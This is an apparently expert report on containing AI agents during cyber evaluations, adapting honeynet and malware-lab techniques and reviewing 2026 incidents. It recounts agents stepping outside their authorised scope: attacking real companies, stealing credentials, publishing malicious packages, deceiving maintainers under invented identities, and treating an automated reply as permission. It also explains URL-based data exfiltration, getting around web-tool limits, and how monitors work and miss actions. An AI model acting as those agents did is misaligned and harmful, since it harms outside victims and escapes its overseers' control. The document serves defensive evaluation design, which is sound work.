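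Kreibich and colleagues believed they could run malware safely until attack traffic and control traffic became indistinguishable. Traffic from agents with general web access has already reached that point. An agent may read a project's documentation, report a real bug and propose a malicious change, all on one website, through one account and with the same types of request.

### Why read-only access is not harmless

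An evaluator might permit GET requests to any site and block every request type that sends data. The agent could then look things up but would apparently be unable to change anything. This is much safer than open access, but it has several weaknesses.

A request can carry data out because the agent chooses the address, and whoever runs the website can see it. An agent could put a password or part of a stolen file into the address, and the website would receive it even if the page did not exist. Willison (2025) explained that attacks of this kind usually trick an AI system into adding private data to an address on the attacker's site. Blocking the system from opening addresses it has made up itself is therefore good protection, though Willison considered a list of permitted sites much stronger.

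Anthropic built such a rule into the web-fetching tool of its Claude chat assistant. According to *How I tricked Claude into leaking your deepest, darkest secrets* (Willison, 2026), the tool could open only exact addresses that the user had typed or a search had returned. Despite this rule, Paul (2026) got Claude to send Paul's name, employer and home town to an outside server through the tool, which Anthropic had designed to be read-only (*The Memory Heist*).

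An agent restricted to a fixed list of pages can still leak information through its choice of which page to request. If it can choose among *k* pages, each request can carry up to log₂ *k* bits. With 1,024 pages, that is 10 bits a request, so 100 requests could carry 125 bytes, enough for a password. The recipient must be able to see which pages the agent opened, so the risk is greatest on sites that an attacker runs and smallest when the evaluator hosts a copy of the pages.

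A request can also trigger an action. By convention, a GET request should not change anything on a website, but a site's designer doesn't have to follow the convention. On a badly designed site, opening an address might delete a record, confirm an order or approve an application, and the agent might not know it had done so.

Some requests are attacks in themselves. Yin and colleagues recorded an intruder who broke into a honeypot's web server by putting a command in the part of a request where a browser normally gives its name and version. A flaw in the server's software made it run the command. A gateway that checked only the request's type and path would have let it through. The proxy can prevent this particular attack by replacing the agent's request with a new one that contains the permitted address and standard values for everything else.

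A website can also answer a request by redirecting the visitor to a different address, so the proxy must check every address from the first to the last. Anthropic's October report describes Claude using link-shortening services, which work by redirection, to get around limits on its web tool.

### Social engineering has no signature

Social engineering means deceiving people into doing what an attacker wants, as an agent tried to do with invented identities in AISI's July test. A signature can detect an attack only if the attack contains something rare in honest traffic. A message asking a maintainer to review a change quickly can be worded the same way whether the sender is real or invented. The deception concerns facts such as who wrote the message and what the code is for, which a filter cannot find in a packet.

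A filter might have recognised the harmful files in some of the agent's messages. The agent also planted instructions for other AI systems to find and follow. These instructions are ordinary text, which an attacker can reword indefinitely. A monitor that uses a language model could interpret a message but couldn't verify its claims.

A gateway can stop an agent from deceiving outsiders only by stopping it from reaching them. It must block requests that create accounts, post comments, send mail, share files or submit forms on every permitted site. A site may offer many ways to do these things, and its owner can add more at any time, so permitting a few specific downloads is easier than finding and blocking every way to send a message.

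## Redirecting traffic meant for outsiders to internal stand-ins

Blocking a connection protects the outsider, but the operator then can't see what the intruder or agent would have done next. Reflection sends the connection to a machine inside the contained network, which answers in the outsider's place. Researchers used it to study worms, which will attack any vulnerable machine they reach. An AI agent may need something particular from the real service, so the evaluator has to build a stand-in that provides it, which is easy for a software download but hard for a website with many human users.

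### Potemkin gave worms new victims

*Scalability, Fidelity, and Containment in the Potemkin Virtual Honeyfarm* (Vrable, Ma and colleagues, 2005) describes a system that could answer traffic to thousands of unused internet addresses with a handful of physical computers. The system started a virtual machine for an address only when traffic arrived there. To do this quickly, it cloned a running virtual machine, and the clones shared memory until one changed it.

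A worm that infected a clone would soon try to spread to other computers on the internet. Potemkin's gateway could reflect these attempts:

1. The worm tries to connect to an outside address.
2. The gateway starts a fresh virtual machine, gives it that address and sends it the connection.
3. The worm attacks the new machine as it would have attacked a stranger's.
4. If the attack works, the new machine starts making connections of its own, and the gateway reflects those too.

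The chain of infections also shows that the attacker is a worm. Cui, Paxson and Weaver built the first version of GQ, the malware farm, to catch worms. According to slides about that version, the researchers identified a worm by checking whether traffic that GQ had redirected to a honeypot led to new outbound connections. GQ monitored more than 250,000 addresses and received 10,000 to 20,000 probes a minute. It could not give each probe a virtual machine, so it had to filter out most of them.

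A test that ends too soon can make a slow worm look harmless. Of the 66 different worms that Kreibich and colleagues caught in early 2006, nine took more than three minutes on average to infect the next machine, and the slowest took nearly eight.

Reflection suits worms because a worm can spread to any machine with the weakness it exploits, regardless of who owns the machine or what is on it. One kind of virtual machine can therefore stand in for any address on the internet.

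Two worms may attack the same outside address, and if the gateway sends both to the same virtual machine, the infections mix. Chen and colleagues extended Potemkin to prevent this by giving each infection its own "universe", a set of honeypots that only that infection could reach. Evaluators should likewise give each run its own stand-ins, so that agents in different runs cannot leave one another notes on an imitation website.

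### Malware that needs its real controller

Reflection does not work for a program that needs something only the real destination has, such as a spam program that gets its address list and message from a controller.

Some researchers built imitation controllers. Kreibich and colleagues describe one such system that ran real botnet programs without an internet connection, and another that ran thousands of them at once. These systems protect outsiders completely, but they take a lot of work to build. The programs also receive only the orders that the researchers wrote, which may be enough to rehearse shutting down a botnet but can't show what criminals are telling their botnet to do today.

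An evaluator can choose a stand-in for each service an agent might use by asking what the agent needs from it. If the agent needs a target to attack, any suitable machine will do. If it needs a particular file, the evaluator can copy the file beforehand. If it needs a reply from a real person, the evaluator has to simulate the person or leave that part out of the test, because the reply can't be copied in advance.

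### GQ's six choices for each connection

An evaluator could use the same six verdicts as GQ's containment server.

| Verdict | What GQ did | A use in an AI evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Forward | It sent the connection to its real destination unchanged | Contacting an outside service whose owner has agreed to take part |
| Rate-limit | It let the connection through at a restricted rate | Protecting that service from heavy use |
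| Drop | It discarded the traffic | Refusing anything the test does not need |
| Redirect | It sent the connection to a different target | Replacing one download server with another that the evaluator trusts |
| Reflect | It sent the connection to a sink server or a purpose-built proxy | Recording what an agent tries to send to an outsider |
| Rewrite | It passed the contents through the containment server, which could change them | Removing private data from a request, or making up the reply |

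GQ could combine these. In one example, an infected machine requests a file called "bot.exe" from a web server. The containment server changes the request to "cleanup.exe", receives that file, and replies to the infected machine that "bot.exe" does not exist.

The containment server could also generate a reply itself without contacting another machine, so the destination did not have to exist. The researchers used this to infect their own machines. A newly started machine requested a program from a nonexistent web server, and the containment server replied with a malware specimen. An evaluator could similarly use one program to simulate many simple websites.

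### Writing a policy by reflecting everything first

GQ's operators redirected each new specimen's traffic to a sink server to find out which narrow requests it needed, allowed only those, and repeated the process.

A sink server reveals more than a firewall that drops traffic. Under TCP, a program normally sends its request only after the other side has accepted the connection, so a firewall that drops the opening packet can log an address and a port but not the request. The sink server accepts the connection and receives the request, although it can read an encrypted request only if the program accepts the server's certificate.

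Kreibich and colleagues also used the sink to sort about 10,000 specimens into families by their first traffic. They did not trust the labels others had given to malware. In February 2010, for instance, they had found a specimen that behaved sometimes like one spam program and sometimes like another.

Evaluators can work out which stand-ins to build by watching an AI agent's traffic, though this is a poor way to decide which outside connections to permit. The evaluator runs the agent with all its traffic redirected to a sink, builds stand-ins for the requests that the task required, and runs the agent again. Some stand-ins will always be missing, but a missing stand-in only makes a request fail, whereas mistakenly permitting a connection to the real internet could harm somebody.

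### How GQ's imitation mail server failed

GQ's simplest sink server took 100 lines of code. The most complicated one, which imitated a mail server, took 800, mainly because spam programs required specific replies.

The spam program Waledac stopped working when the sink did not greet it as Google's mail server would. The researchers had therefore let it send the one real test message that got their machines blacklisted. They then changed the sink to connect to the real mail server, copy its greeting and repeat it to Waledac. This meant the sink still had to contact the server it was meant to replace. An evaluator should collect such details before the test, from a machine that the agent cannot use.

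Another failure was harder to notice. Some spam programs broke the email standard in small ways, such as greeting the server twice or leaving out the brackets around an address. The sink enforced the standard so strictly that these programs never got as far as sending a message. Because there were many connections, the researchers assumed the sink was working until they saw how few messages had arrived. Evaluators should likewise check that an agent can complete a real task with a stand-in, not just connect to it.

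The researchers could also make the mail sink fail on purpose. They set it to drop some connections at random, so only 93,340 of the Grum spam program's 144,997 connections became mail sessions. When they studied the Storm botnet, they produced particular errors to learn what the codes in its delivery reports meant. An evaluator could also make a download fail to see whether the agent reports the problem or looks for a way around it. This would be useful because several of the 2026 incidents began when an agent could not complete its task as intended.

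Kreibich and colleagues expected an arms race if malware checked replies more closely. Criminals could, for example, add some of their own addresses to a spam list and stop any machine whose messages did not arrive there. No imitation mail server could pass this check without delivering real spam. An agent with some live internet access could run a similar check by posting a message on an imitation site and looking for it on the real one. Stand-ins are therefore more convincing when the agent has no live access.

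### Handing a live session to a better stand-in

A detailed stand-in takes more work and computing power than a simple one, and most connections do not need it. Honeybrid, the honeynet program with the packet limit, can start with a simple imitation and switch to a real machine during the same connection:

1. The simple imitation accepts the connection and gives the first replies. Honeybrid keeps a copy of everything the attacker sends.
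2. If the traffic meets a condition that the operator has set, such as an unfamiliar request, Honeybrid opens a connection to a full honeypot and replays the attacker's packets to it.
3. Once the full honeypot has caught up, Honeybrid sends it all further traffic. It adjusts the numbers that TCP uses to keep data in order, so the attacker's connection continues without a break.

The replay can fail if the two machines give different replies. For example, a login service may send each visitor a new random value, so the attacker's answer to the first machine's value will be wrong for the second.

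An evaluator could use the same idea for a code-hosting site. Stored pages would be enough while the agent only reads. If it tries to create an account or propose a change, the gateway could redirect its requests to a working copy of the site with simulated users. The switch is easier than it was for Honeybrid because each web request is largely self-contained, so the gateway can switch between requests, often without any replay. But encryption makes it harder, because the evaluator has to make the switch at a proxy that can decrypt the traffic.

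### Four requests from one agent

Suppose an evaluator asks an agent to break into a simulated company's web server, which runs an old version of a real program. The sandbox has no route to the internet. The agent tries to install a scanning tool, read the program's documentation, search for known weaknesses in that version, and open an account on the code-hosting site where the program's developers work.

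The internal name server resolves familiar website names to the addresses of internal machines. The table shows what each machine could provide and roughly how long one engineer would need to build it.

| The agent asks for | What should answer | Cost to build | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A software package | A local mirror: a fixed copy of selected packages | One or two days, plus disk space | The agent may want a package that nobody copied |
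| A documentation page | A stored copy of the site | A few hours for each site | Search boxes and logins do not work |
| A search result | A simulated service: a search engine that covers only stored pages | Several days, and longer to collect the pages | Results are few and may be out of date |
| A new account on a code-hosting site | A refusal that gives the reason | Less than an hour | The evaluator does not see what the agent would have done with the account |

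The local mirror must include all the dependencies of the chosen packages. The evaluator can find these by installing each tool once in an identical sandbox. A complete copy of PyPI would take up tens of terabytes, but a few thousand packages fit on an ordinary disk.

The mirror should also refuse uploads in a capability test. In a test of conduct, an imitation registry could instead accept a malicious package and let simulated employees install it. If Anthropic had used an imitation registry and blocked every other route out of the test network, it could have watched Mythos 5 publish its malicious package without any outside system installing it.

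The stored documentation should include the whole manual, because keeping only the pages that help with the task would give the agent hints.

The same problem affects the search service, which needs many irrelevant pages so that the agent still has to choose among results. A language model could write results for any query, saving the work of collecting pages, but it might describe a weakness that does not exist. The agent could then waste hours on it, and the evaluator would record an undeserved failure. Invented results are more acceptable in a test of conduct, where the evaluator mainly wants to know what the agent tries to do.

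The agent does not need the new account to break into the company's server, so refusing to create it has little effect on the capability test. Evaluators should tell the agent in the refusal that creating accounts is outside the test, because a persistent agent may try to get around an unexplained error.

To test whether the agent would deceive the developers, the evaluator needs a working imitation of the site. Free code-hosting software exists, so most of the work is filling the site with believable projects and simulating the people. This could take weeks, but evaluators can adapt existing copies. WebArena, a set of tests for web-browsing agents released in 2023, includes working copies of a shop, a forum and a code-hosting site. REAL, a similar set from 2025, has replicas of 11 well-known websites. Both use copies to make results repeatable, but the copies also keep agents away from the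 real sites.

### Certificates and missing content

A stand-in for an encrypted website needs a certificate in that site's name. The evaluator can sign one with a private certificate authority, the same kind that an inspecting proxy uses, but may have to install that authority in several places because many Python programs do not use the operating system's list of trusted authorities.

Some software systems sign packages as well as encrypting the connection that carries them. This makes packages simpler in one respect, because a mirror that copies the files unchanged keeps the signatures valid. If the evaluator edits a package, however, the agent's software may refuse to install it.

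Missing content is a bigger problem, because an agent may know the real site from its training. It may remember a newer version of a package than the mirror holds, or a large project that is absent from the imitation code-hosting site. In a capability test, the evaluator should tell the agent which services are copies and when they were made, so that it has no reason to spend time working out why a page is missing. A test of conduct may depend on the agent believing the site is real, so the copy's content has to match the original much more closely.

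Simulated replies can be fairly convincing when the simulator has good material. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test in which researchers restarted old coding tasks and had a language model imitate the replies of the agent's tools. Another model then compared each new record with the original and tried to pick the real one. It picked the simulated record 42.6% of the time, where 50% would mean it could not tell them apart. But the simulator had a reconstruction of the original files, and an evaluator imitating an outside website will usually have less to work from.

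### Names and addresses that belong to nobody

Stand-ins protect outsiders only while the gateway works. If someone leaves a connection open, a request meant for an invented company may reach a real one, as happened in Irregular's tests. Checking that a name is unused does not solve this, because somebody may register it later.

Internet standards reserve some names, including those ending in ".test", ".example" and ".invalid", so that nobody can register them. If an agent looks up a company at a ".test" name and the request escapes to the internet, the public name system will report that the name does not exist. The evaluator loses the run, but the agent will not have reached anyone.

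The standards also reserve some blocks of addresses, including all those that begin with 10, for private networks, and the public internet does not carry traffic to them. A machine in the evaluator's own offices could still have one of these addresses, so a test network should use a range that the organisation uses nowhere else. Other blocks, such as 192.0.2.0 to 192.0.2.255, are reserved for examples in documentation, and no organisation should be using them for real machines.

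A name ending in ".test" makes it obvious that the company is fictional. An evaluator who needs a more natural name can register an ordinary one. An escaped request then goes to the evaluator's own server, which can raise an alarm. The evaluator must renew the registration for as long as anyone might run the test, because a stranger could buy the name if it lapses.

Every other invented identifier needs the same care. Email addresses can use a reserved domain name. Package names are harder, because anyone can claim an unused one on a public software registry, as Mythos 5 did. If the scenario mentions an invented package, the evaluator should first register a harmless package under that name, or instead use the name of a package it already controls.

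Reserved names do not stop an agent with an open connection from searching for an invented company and finding a real one with a similar name. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name nearly matched that of its fictional target. Reserved names are still worth using because they take almost no effort and do not depend on a working gateway, but they prevent only exact matches.

### Stand-ins that exposed harmful conduct

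A stand-in can also serve as bait. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI modified some of the hardest problems in ExploitGym, the hacking test involved in that incident, by planting flags in nearby services that the agent had no permission to attack. One was an imitation package registry with a weakness that let an ordinary user become an administrator. At its highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on the bait in 55.4% of runs. GPT-6 Astra never did, and it solved the assigned problem legitimately in 1.3% of runs.

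OpenAI also gave two models, Sol and Astra, a browsing task with no internet connection and let them find a simulated message board with instructions to disclose private information or approve improper access. Both almost always found it. Sol engaged with the board in 84% of runs and followed the instructions in 52%, while Astra engaged in 27% and followed none. If the board had been real, any private information they disclosed could have reached other people.

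AISI went further by simulating the outside world as well as the bait. *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (AISI, 2026) describes a study based on the year's real incidents, including AISI's own in July. The researchers switched off the filters that block dangerous cyber activity and gave Astra a difficult hacking test in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. They used a tool called Petri, in which other language models make up the result of every action the agent takes, such as running a command or sending a message. Astra therefore had no real network to reach.

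Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations* that Astra carried out a full attack on an outside software project in 29.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 never did on a smaller set of tests. Typically, Astra chose a project, wrote malicious code for it and submitted the code for review under invented identities. In some runs it first made harmless contributions to gain trust, posted supportive comments from other fake accounts or argued against accurate security reviews. Mythos 5 did something very similar to a real project in July.

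The researchers then told Astra more plainly that anything not on the target list was out of scope. In the ten scenarios most likely to produce an attack, full attacks fell from 26 in 50 runs to 4 in 49.

OpenAI's system card, published more than three weeks before AISI's report, gives separate figures for AISI's testing. Astra attacked in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention whether it could use the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled out internet use. At that lower rate, an evaluator would still see about 40 attacks in 10,000 runs.

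Astra often asked for permission before acting, but the only reply was an automated message telling it to use its best judgement. According to Constantin, Astra sometimes took this message as approval even after noting that no human had written it. An evaluator should therefore make any automatic reply a clear "no", or pause the run until a person can answer.

The study gives good evidence of what Astra will attempt in such a setting, but it cannot show whether the attacks would succeed, because a language model decided whether each simulated developer accepted the malicious code. Real developers might be more or less careful. Astra often considered that its surroundings might be simulated, and sometimes correctly pointed out mistakes in them. It may have attacked partly because it thought the setting might not be real. However, OpenAI notes that models in earlier incidents mistook real systems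 for simulated ones before attacking them, so the same reasoning could lead to real harm.

The choice of stand-in changed which model looked safer. Astra did much better than Sol when the bait was a weak package registry, and much worse when it was a software project with people to deceive. An evaluator who had tried only the registry would have seen no sign that Astra attacks systems outside its task.

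## Watching runs and stopping them

Any gateway can fail or let through something unexpected, so someone who can step in has to be watching. The Honeynet Project told operators that a honeynet "requires constant supervision" even with connection limits and an inline filter. Ideally, an experienced administrator would watch it around the clock, but groups without the staff for that could use automatic alerts. AI evaluations need similar supervision, and in several of the 2026 incidents they did not have it.

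### What honeynet operators recorded

The Project recorded firewall logs, full packets and activity on the honeypot, because no single record was enough. The firewall log lists every connection in or out, and the packets show what each connection carried. The Project captured the packets with a separate program from the inline filter, so that one failure would not stop both the filtering and the recording.

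An intruder's keystrokes on the honeypot may show that the intruder started a tool, but the operator needs the tool itself or its traffic to learn what it does.

At first, operators could read intruders' keystrokes from network traffic, but when intruders began using encrypted logins, operators had to record on the honeypot itself. The Project's hidden recorder, Sebek, sent its records to the gateway or another logging machine because an intruder might have found them if they were stored on the honeypot. Sebek hid this traffic from anyone using a honeypot where it was installed, but an intruder who took over a honeypot without Sebek on the same network could read the records that the others were sending.

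Evaluators can record an agent's activity much more easily than honeynet operators can record an intruder's. The scaffolding carries each command to the sandbox and each result back, so it can save a transcript, often including the agent's written reasoning, where the agent cannot reach it. But like a keystroke log, a transcript can miss what a script does once the agent starts it. The transcript shows the script and whatever it prints, which may leave out most of the connections it makes, so evaluators still need firewall logs and captured packets.

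The Project suggested using Swatch for alerts about outbound connections. Swatch searches logs for patterns the operator has chosen, and when it finds one, it can send an email, make a phone call or start another program. An evaluator could use the same kind of rule to pause a run automatically.

### How long the 2026 incidents went unnoticed

The table shows the time from the first known action against an outsider to when the evaluator noticed. For OpenAI, it covers only the attack on Hugging Face.

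| Incident | First action | Noticed | Time unnoticed | What revealed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | 25 July | 28 July | About 3 days | A general security alert about Tor traffic |
| OpenAI | 11 July | 19–20 July | 8 to 9 days | An alert about unusual account activity inside OpenAI |
| Anthropic, earliest of the three cases disclosed in July | April | 24 July | 12 to 16 weeks | A review of old transcripts |
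| Anthropic, fourth case | January | After the July review | About 6 months or more | A further search of transcripts |

None of these discoveries came from a monitor built to watch the evaluation as it ran. AISI did best because its security team was watching the wider network. The evaluation team began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes of the alert, and AISI ended all the runs and isolated the machines within an hour.

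OpenAI discovered its connection to the Hugging Face attack almost by accident. On 17 July, after Hugging Face announced the break-in, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether its own data was affected. The alert on 19 July concerned OpenAI's own package service, and nothing connected it to Hugging Face until the next day.

OpenAI had also noticed warning signs in May, June and early July, and each time its tests continued or soon resumed. It says the leaders responsible for incident response did not understand at the time how significant the message board was. More alerts would probably not have solved this problem.

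The times in the table cover only incidents that somebody found. In Insurance Journal's *AI Firms Debate Putting Cyber Tests Online After Model Hacks* (2026), Gabriel Bernadett-Shapiro, a research scientist at the security company SentinelOne, says there may be victims nobody knows about.

### Searching old transcripts

Anthropic began its review on 23 July, stopped all its cyber evaluations that day, and had found three incidents by the next day. Evidence of the earliest incident had been in its records since April. A search that takes a day or two could be a routine step after every batch of runs.

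The first search missed the January case, which *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident* (Muncaster, 2026) reported on 10 September. The later scan covered about 481 million transcripts, according to *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* (Stan, 2026), and was roughly 3,400 times as large as the first. Anthropic found nothing else as severe in it.

That is fairly good evidence that break-ins of this kind were rare at Anthropic. It is weaker evidence about milder conduct, since a search finds only what it is designed to find, and Anthropic disclosed several milder cases in October.

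### Checking actions before they run

Searching old transcripts can help victims recover, but only after the attack has happened. A live monitor can raise an alert while the agent is still working, which limits what the agent does next. To prevent the first harmful action, the monitor has to check each action before allowing it to run.

In August AISI promised to add a live monitor to its cyber tests that could flag or block out-of-scope actions. On 1 October it announced that real-time monitoring was in place.

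Apollo Research's *Announcing Watcher Live* shows how a monitor can rule on every action without using an expensive model each time. The product, from an AI safety company, works with coding agents and has three stages:

1. Fixed rules approve or deny the simplest actions. On Apollo's own traffic, they settle 55% of all actions.
2. A fast, cheap language model reads the rest and passes on anything doubtful, about 6% of all actions.
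3. A more powerful model makes the final decision on those.

At the rates seen in Apollo's internal traffic, the rules would settle about 550 of every 1,000 actions, the cheap model would read the other 450, and the powerful model would read about 60. In a hacking test, many legitimate actions are attacks, so the cheap model would probably pass far more of them to the powerful one. The monitor therefore needs a list of permitted targets so that it can check whether an attack is aimed at one of them.

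Watcher Live approves read-only actions by default. An evaluator who permits any outside access should change this default, because read-only web requests can be harmful.

Evaluators cannot simply switch the developers' usual misuse filters back on. OpenAI found that its filters would have flagged the work in ExploitGym, the test behind the Hugging Face incident, as unsafe, which would have interfered with the test. OpenAI's "auto-review" feature, in which a second model checks actions that need extra permissions before they run, looks more promising. When OpenAI tried it on records from the incident, it flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested. But nobody can tell from those records what the agents would have done next if auto-review had blocked them.

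False alarms also limit how strict a monitor can be. A monitor that wrongly stops 1% of harmless actions would interrupt a run containing 1,000 of them about ten times. If a person had to clear each interruption, a test with 100 runs would require about 1,000 decisions, and tired staff might start approving actions without looking closely. It is better for the monitor to refuse doubtful actions by itself and call a person only for serious or repeated ones.

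### What a monitor should read

A monitor can read the agent's actions, its written reasoning or both. OpenAI has expanded a system that examines available reasoning, individual actions and sequences of actions. Reasoning can reveal a plan before the agent carries it out. Sequences matter because actions that can look harmless on their own may together be part of a deception, such as creating an account and proposing a code change under an invented name.

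OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes the company's monitoring as a series of layers. The first uses activation probes, which are small programs that look for patterns in a model's internal calculations. The later layers are, in order, a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent, an automated investigation and a human response.

There is a good case for a second monitor that sees only the agent's actions and their results, not its reasoning. In the Irregular tests, Mythos 5 kept explaining away signs that it was on the real internet, and a monitor that read those explanations might have accepted them. Copies of Mythos 5 that saw each result without its context recognised the real internet far more often than the original agent had. That experiment did not test a monitor, but it suggests that leaving out the agent's account of events can make it easier to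 judge whether its actions are reaching the real internet.

The agent's reasoning is still worth reading. Anthropic later put two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, through a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident. They took harmful actions substantially less often, though still at rates Anthropic found concerning, and each time they did, they first stated that their environment was simulated. Such a statement could prompt a closer check, but it would be a poor alarm by itself because the environment in most cyber tests really is simulated.

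Any of these monitors can miss a harmful action. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) warns that researchers have a poor understanding of how well many monitoring methods work, and that some of the most useful ones could become less effective as AI develops. Evaluators should therefore use monitoring in addition to the network block, and never loosen the block because a monitor is running.

### What an agent can do in 30 minutes

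OpenAI aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes after its monitors flag concerning activity. The most severe alerts page staff at any hour. If the teams cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, the company expects them to pause the activity. Even if everyone met these targets, an agent could keep working for up to an hour after it was flagged, in addition to the time the monitors took to detect the activity.

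The number of actions that *n* agents complete before they stop is:

*nr*(*d* + *s*)

*r* is the number of actions each agent takes per minute, *d* is the delay in minutes before the alert, and *s* is the time from the alert to the shutdown. The table uses an illustrative rate of two actions per minute.

| Total delay | Actions by one agent | Actions by 100 agents |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 60 | 6,000 |
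| 1 hour | 120 | 12,000 |
| 5 hours 34 minutes | 668 | 66,800 |
| 3 days | 8,640 | 864,000 |

Most of these actions would be harmless, but a few could do a lot of damage. OpenAI's timeline shows that its agents first extracted internal data from a Hugging Face machine at 04:38 UTC on 11 July. Within 26 minutes, they had posted live Hugging Face credentials on their message board for other agents to use. On 26 June, they created two administrator accounts on the package service within 22 minutes of getting an administrator token.

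The delay of 5 hours 34 minutes in the table is also real, measured from OpenAI's alert on 19 July to when responders began stopping the tests. During that time, agents used stolen credentials to read 956 secrets, such as keys and passwords, from a cloud storage service, and took full control of one of the machines running the package service. They captured the flag for one of their tests three minutes before the shutdown began.

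OpenAI says its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. If the team had then stopped the runs, that would probably have prevented the worst damage. The page might still have come too late for the Modal customer whose program the agents took over, because the agents first ran code there about 44 hours before they extracted anything from Hugging Face. OpenAI also reached its conclusion about the monitoring after studying the incident, when it knew what to look for.

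An alert within 30 minutes is a large improvement on eight days, but it is still too slow to be the main protection when an agent can reach outsiders. Evaluators should block any action that would reach outsiders before it runs.

### Stopping a run

The person who receives an alert should have the authority and the means to stop the run immediately. Stopping for a false alarm usually wastes some computing time and means repeating the test, while waiting for a manager could let an attack spread. OpenAI now lets paged responders end an experiment, and is building a system to end evaluations automatically if nobody answers. Restarting deserves more caution, and someone other than the team that wants the results should approve it.

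Evaluators should cut the network connection first, because ending the agent may not stop the programs it has started. In the Hugging Face attack, agents installed a script on the company's machines, and the script fetched new commands from a public dataset every five seconds. Shutting down a sandbox at OpenAI would not have removed that script. Evaluators also have to find out what the agent left on other systems and ask the owners to help remove it.

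Shutdown also has to cover every copy of the model that might behave in the same way. AISI ended the runs and also disabled internal access to its most capable models. OpenAI reported on 23 July that it had shut down all work using the family of research models involved, but then found another version still in use and stopped it on 29 July. A list of where each model is running would make a full shutdown much faster. OpenAI is developing tools that can halt work across the company by agent, task or type of evaluation.

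Responders have to replace signing keys and any shared credentials, and delete accounts that agents have made, because an agent with a signing key can create new credentials after its password is revoked. On 13 July, OpenAI's agents stole the key that the package service used to sign its access tokens. Six days later, agents running a different model found key material and code that the earlier agents had left in a readable part of the service, and used them to create a new administrator token. OpenAI's responders removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had made and disabled 311 storage areas that agents had used for messages.

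Responders should save the evidence before cleaning up. Many evaluation systems delete a sandbox when its run ends, which could destroy the only copy of an attack program. Responders should disconnect the machine, copy its disk and memory, and save the transcript, firewall logs and packets. OpenAI preserved the package service's storage when it took the service offline on 5 July. Responders should store the copies where no agent can read them, since they may contain working keys and attack code.

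### Telling the people affected

A stolen password usually works until its owner changes it, so evaluators should contact the owner as soon as they suspect an agent has taken one. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 20 July, the day it found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them. In its own investigation, Hugging Face also found OpenAI's server name and an outside storage account that the agents had used. Because both companies had good records, they could link the two incidents within a day.

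Anthropic identified its first three incidents on Friday 24 July and notified the affected organisations on Monday. The break-ins had happened some time earlier, so waiting over the weekend may have made little difference, but Anthropic could not have been sure that the exposed credentials were safe.

The first message can be short, but it should give the times, the accounts and addresses involved, what the agent took or changed, and anything it may have left behind. Anthropic gave the operators of PyPI, the Python software registry, technical details for recognising the agent's activity. OpenAI reported the flaws its agents had found to JFrog, the maker of its package service, whose other customers could have been vulnerable too.

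People an agent has tried to deceive also need to be told, even if the attempt failed. AISI worked with GitHub to notify the users its agents had interacted with. Without that notice, a maintainer who has argued with several people the agent invented may go on treating them as real, or start to distrust genuine contributors.

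## What containment costs in realism

Controls that keep an agent away from outsiders also make a test less like the conditions a real attacker would meet. This can distort the results in three ways:

- **Missing tools or information.** The agent cannot fetch something it would have outside the test, so it may fail at a task it could otherwise do.
- **Changed behaviour.** The agent notices the controls and acts differently because of them.
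- **Absent outsiders.** Some events depend on real people or systems outside the test, such as a software maintainer reading a message, so they never happen.

Malware researchers measured some of these effects long before anyone tested AI agents' hacking ability. They found that a closed network can hide much of what malware does. The case against closed testing is weaker for AI agents than for malware, because open access also distorts results and two OpenAI models solved AISI's hardest cyber range in a test that reportedly had no internet access.

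### Malware that did less in isolation

In *Understanding Malware’s Network Behaviors using Fantasm*, Deng, Shi and Mirkovic (2017) ran the same malware with and without a limited internet connection. They downloaded 29,319 specimens in March 2017 and kept the 19,007 that more than half of the antivirus products they consulted labelled malicious. They then chose 2,994 of these at random, trying to take equal numbers of worms, viruses, ransomware and other kinds.

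The researchers ran each specimen for five minutes under each arrangement and recorded all its traffic. They used physical computers, so a specimen that looked for a virtual machine would not find one. They also replaced names that would have revealed the laboratory, and reinstalled each computer before the next specimen.

Under full containment, no traffic left the laboratory. Under partial containment, the researchers chose how to treat each kind of traffic by considering whether the malware needed it, whether they could fake the reply, and how risky it was:

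- They let name lookups and web requests out, because malware often needs them and the replies are hard to predict.
- They sent file transfers, email and pings to imitation services, which accepted any password or message.
- They dropped everything else.
- They counted connections that received no reply, which can be a sign of scanning or flooding, and ended the run if a specimen made too many.

The table shows what happened. A "flow" is all the traffic between one pair of addresses and ports.

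| Result | Specimens | Share of all 2,994 |
|---|---|---|
| No network activity | 1,257 | 42% |
| Network activity, with more flows under partial containment | 1,354 | 45% |
| Network activity, with no more flows under partial containment | 383 | 13% |

Deng and colleagues report that 78% of the specimens that used the network (1,354 of 1,737) were more active on it with limited access than in isolation. That figure would include a specimen that made 20 flows in isolation and 21 with access, so it doesn't measure how many stopped communicating under full containment. The 1,257 inactive specimens don't show that isolation stopped them either, because they may have been waiting for a trigger or may communicate too rarely for a five-minute run to catch.

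The researchers call the 78% "environment-sensitive", and some of this malware probably did detect its surroundings. Nearly half of the active specimens sent pings, which malware can use to check for a working connection. But a program that looks up a name and gets no answer has no address to connect to, so it makes fewer flows even if it detects nothing. The study shows that isolation changes what researchers see, but it doesn't separate the effect of missing information from the effect of detection. An evaluator needs to know which caused the change, because a local copy of a file can supply missing information but won't fool an agent that has recognised the test.

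Even a live connection could not restore all of the malware's behavior. The samples looked up 5,548 domain names, 94% of which were absent from a large ranking of websites. The researchers checked 20 of these obscure names by hand, and none had a valid DNS record. If the criminals who ran the servers behind those names had gone, internet access would not show how the malware responded to their commands.

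Deng and colleagues say their rules guaranteed safety to outsiders. In twelve weeks they received no complaints, and their address appeared on none of the 203 blacklists they checked. These results are encouraging, but the rules allowed outbound web traffic, which can carry an attack in a single request, and most victims of a failed attack would never complain.

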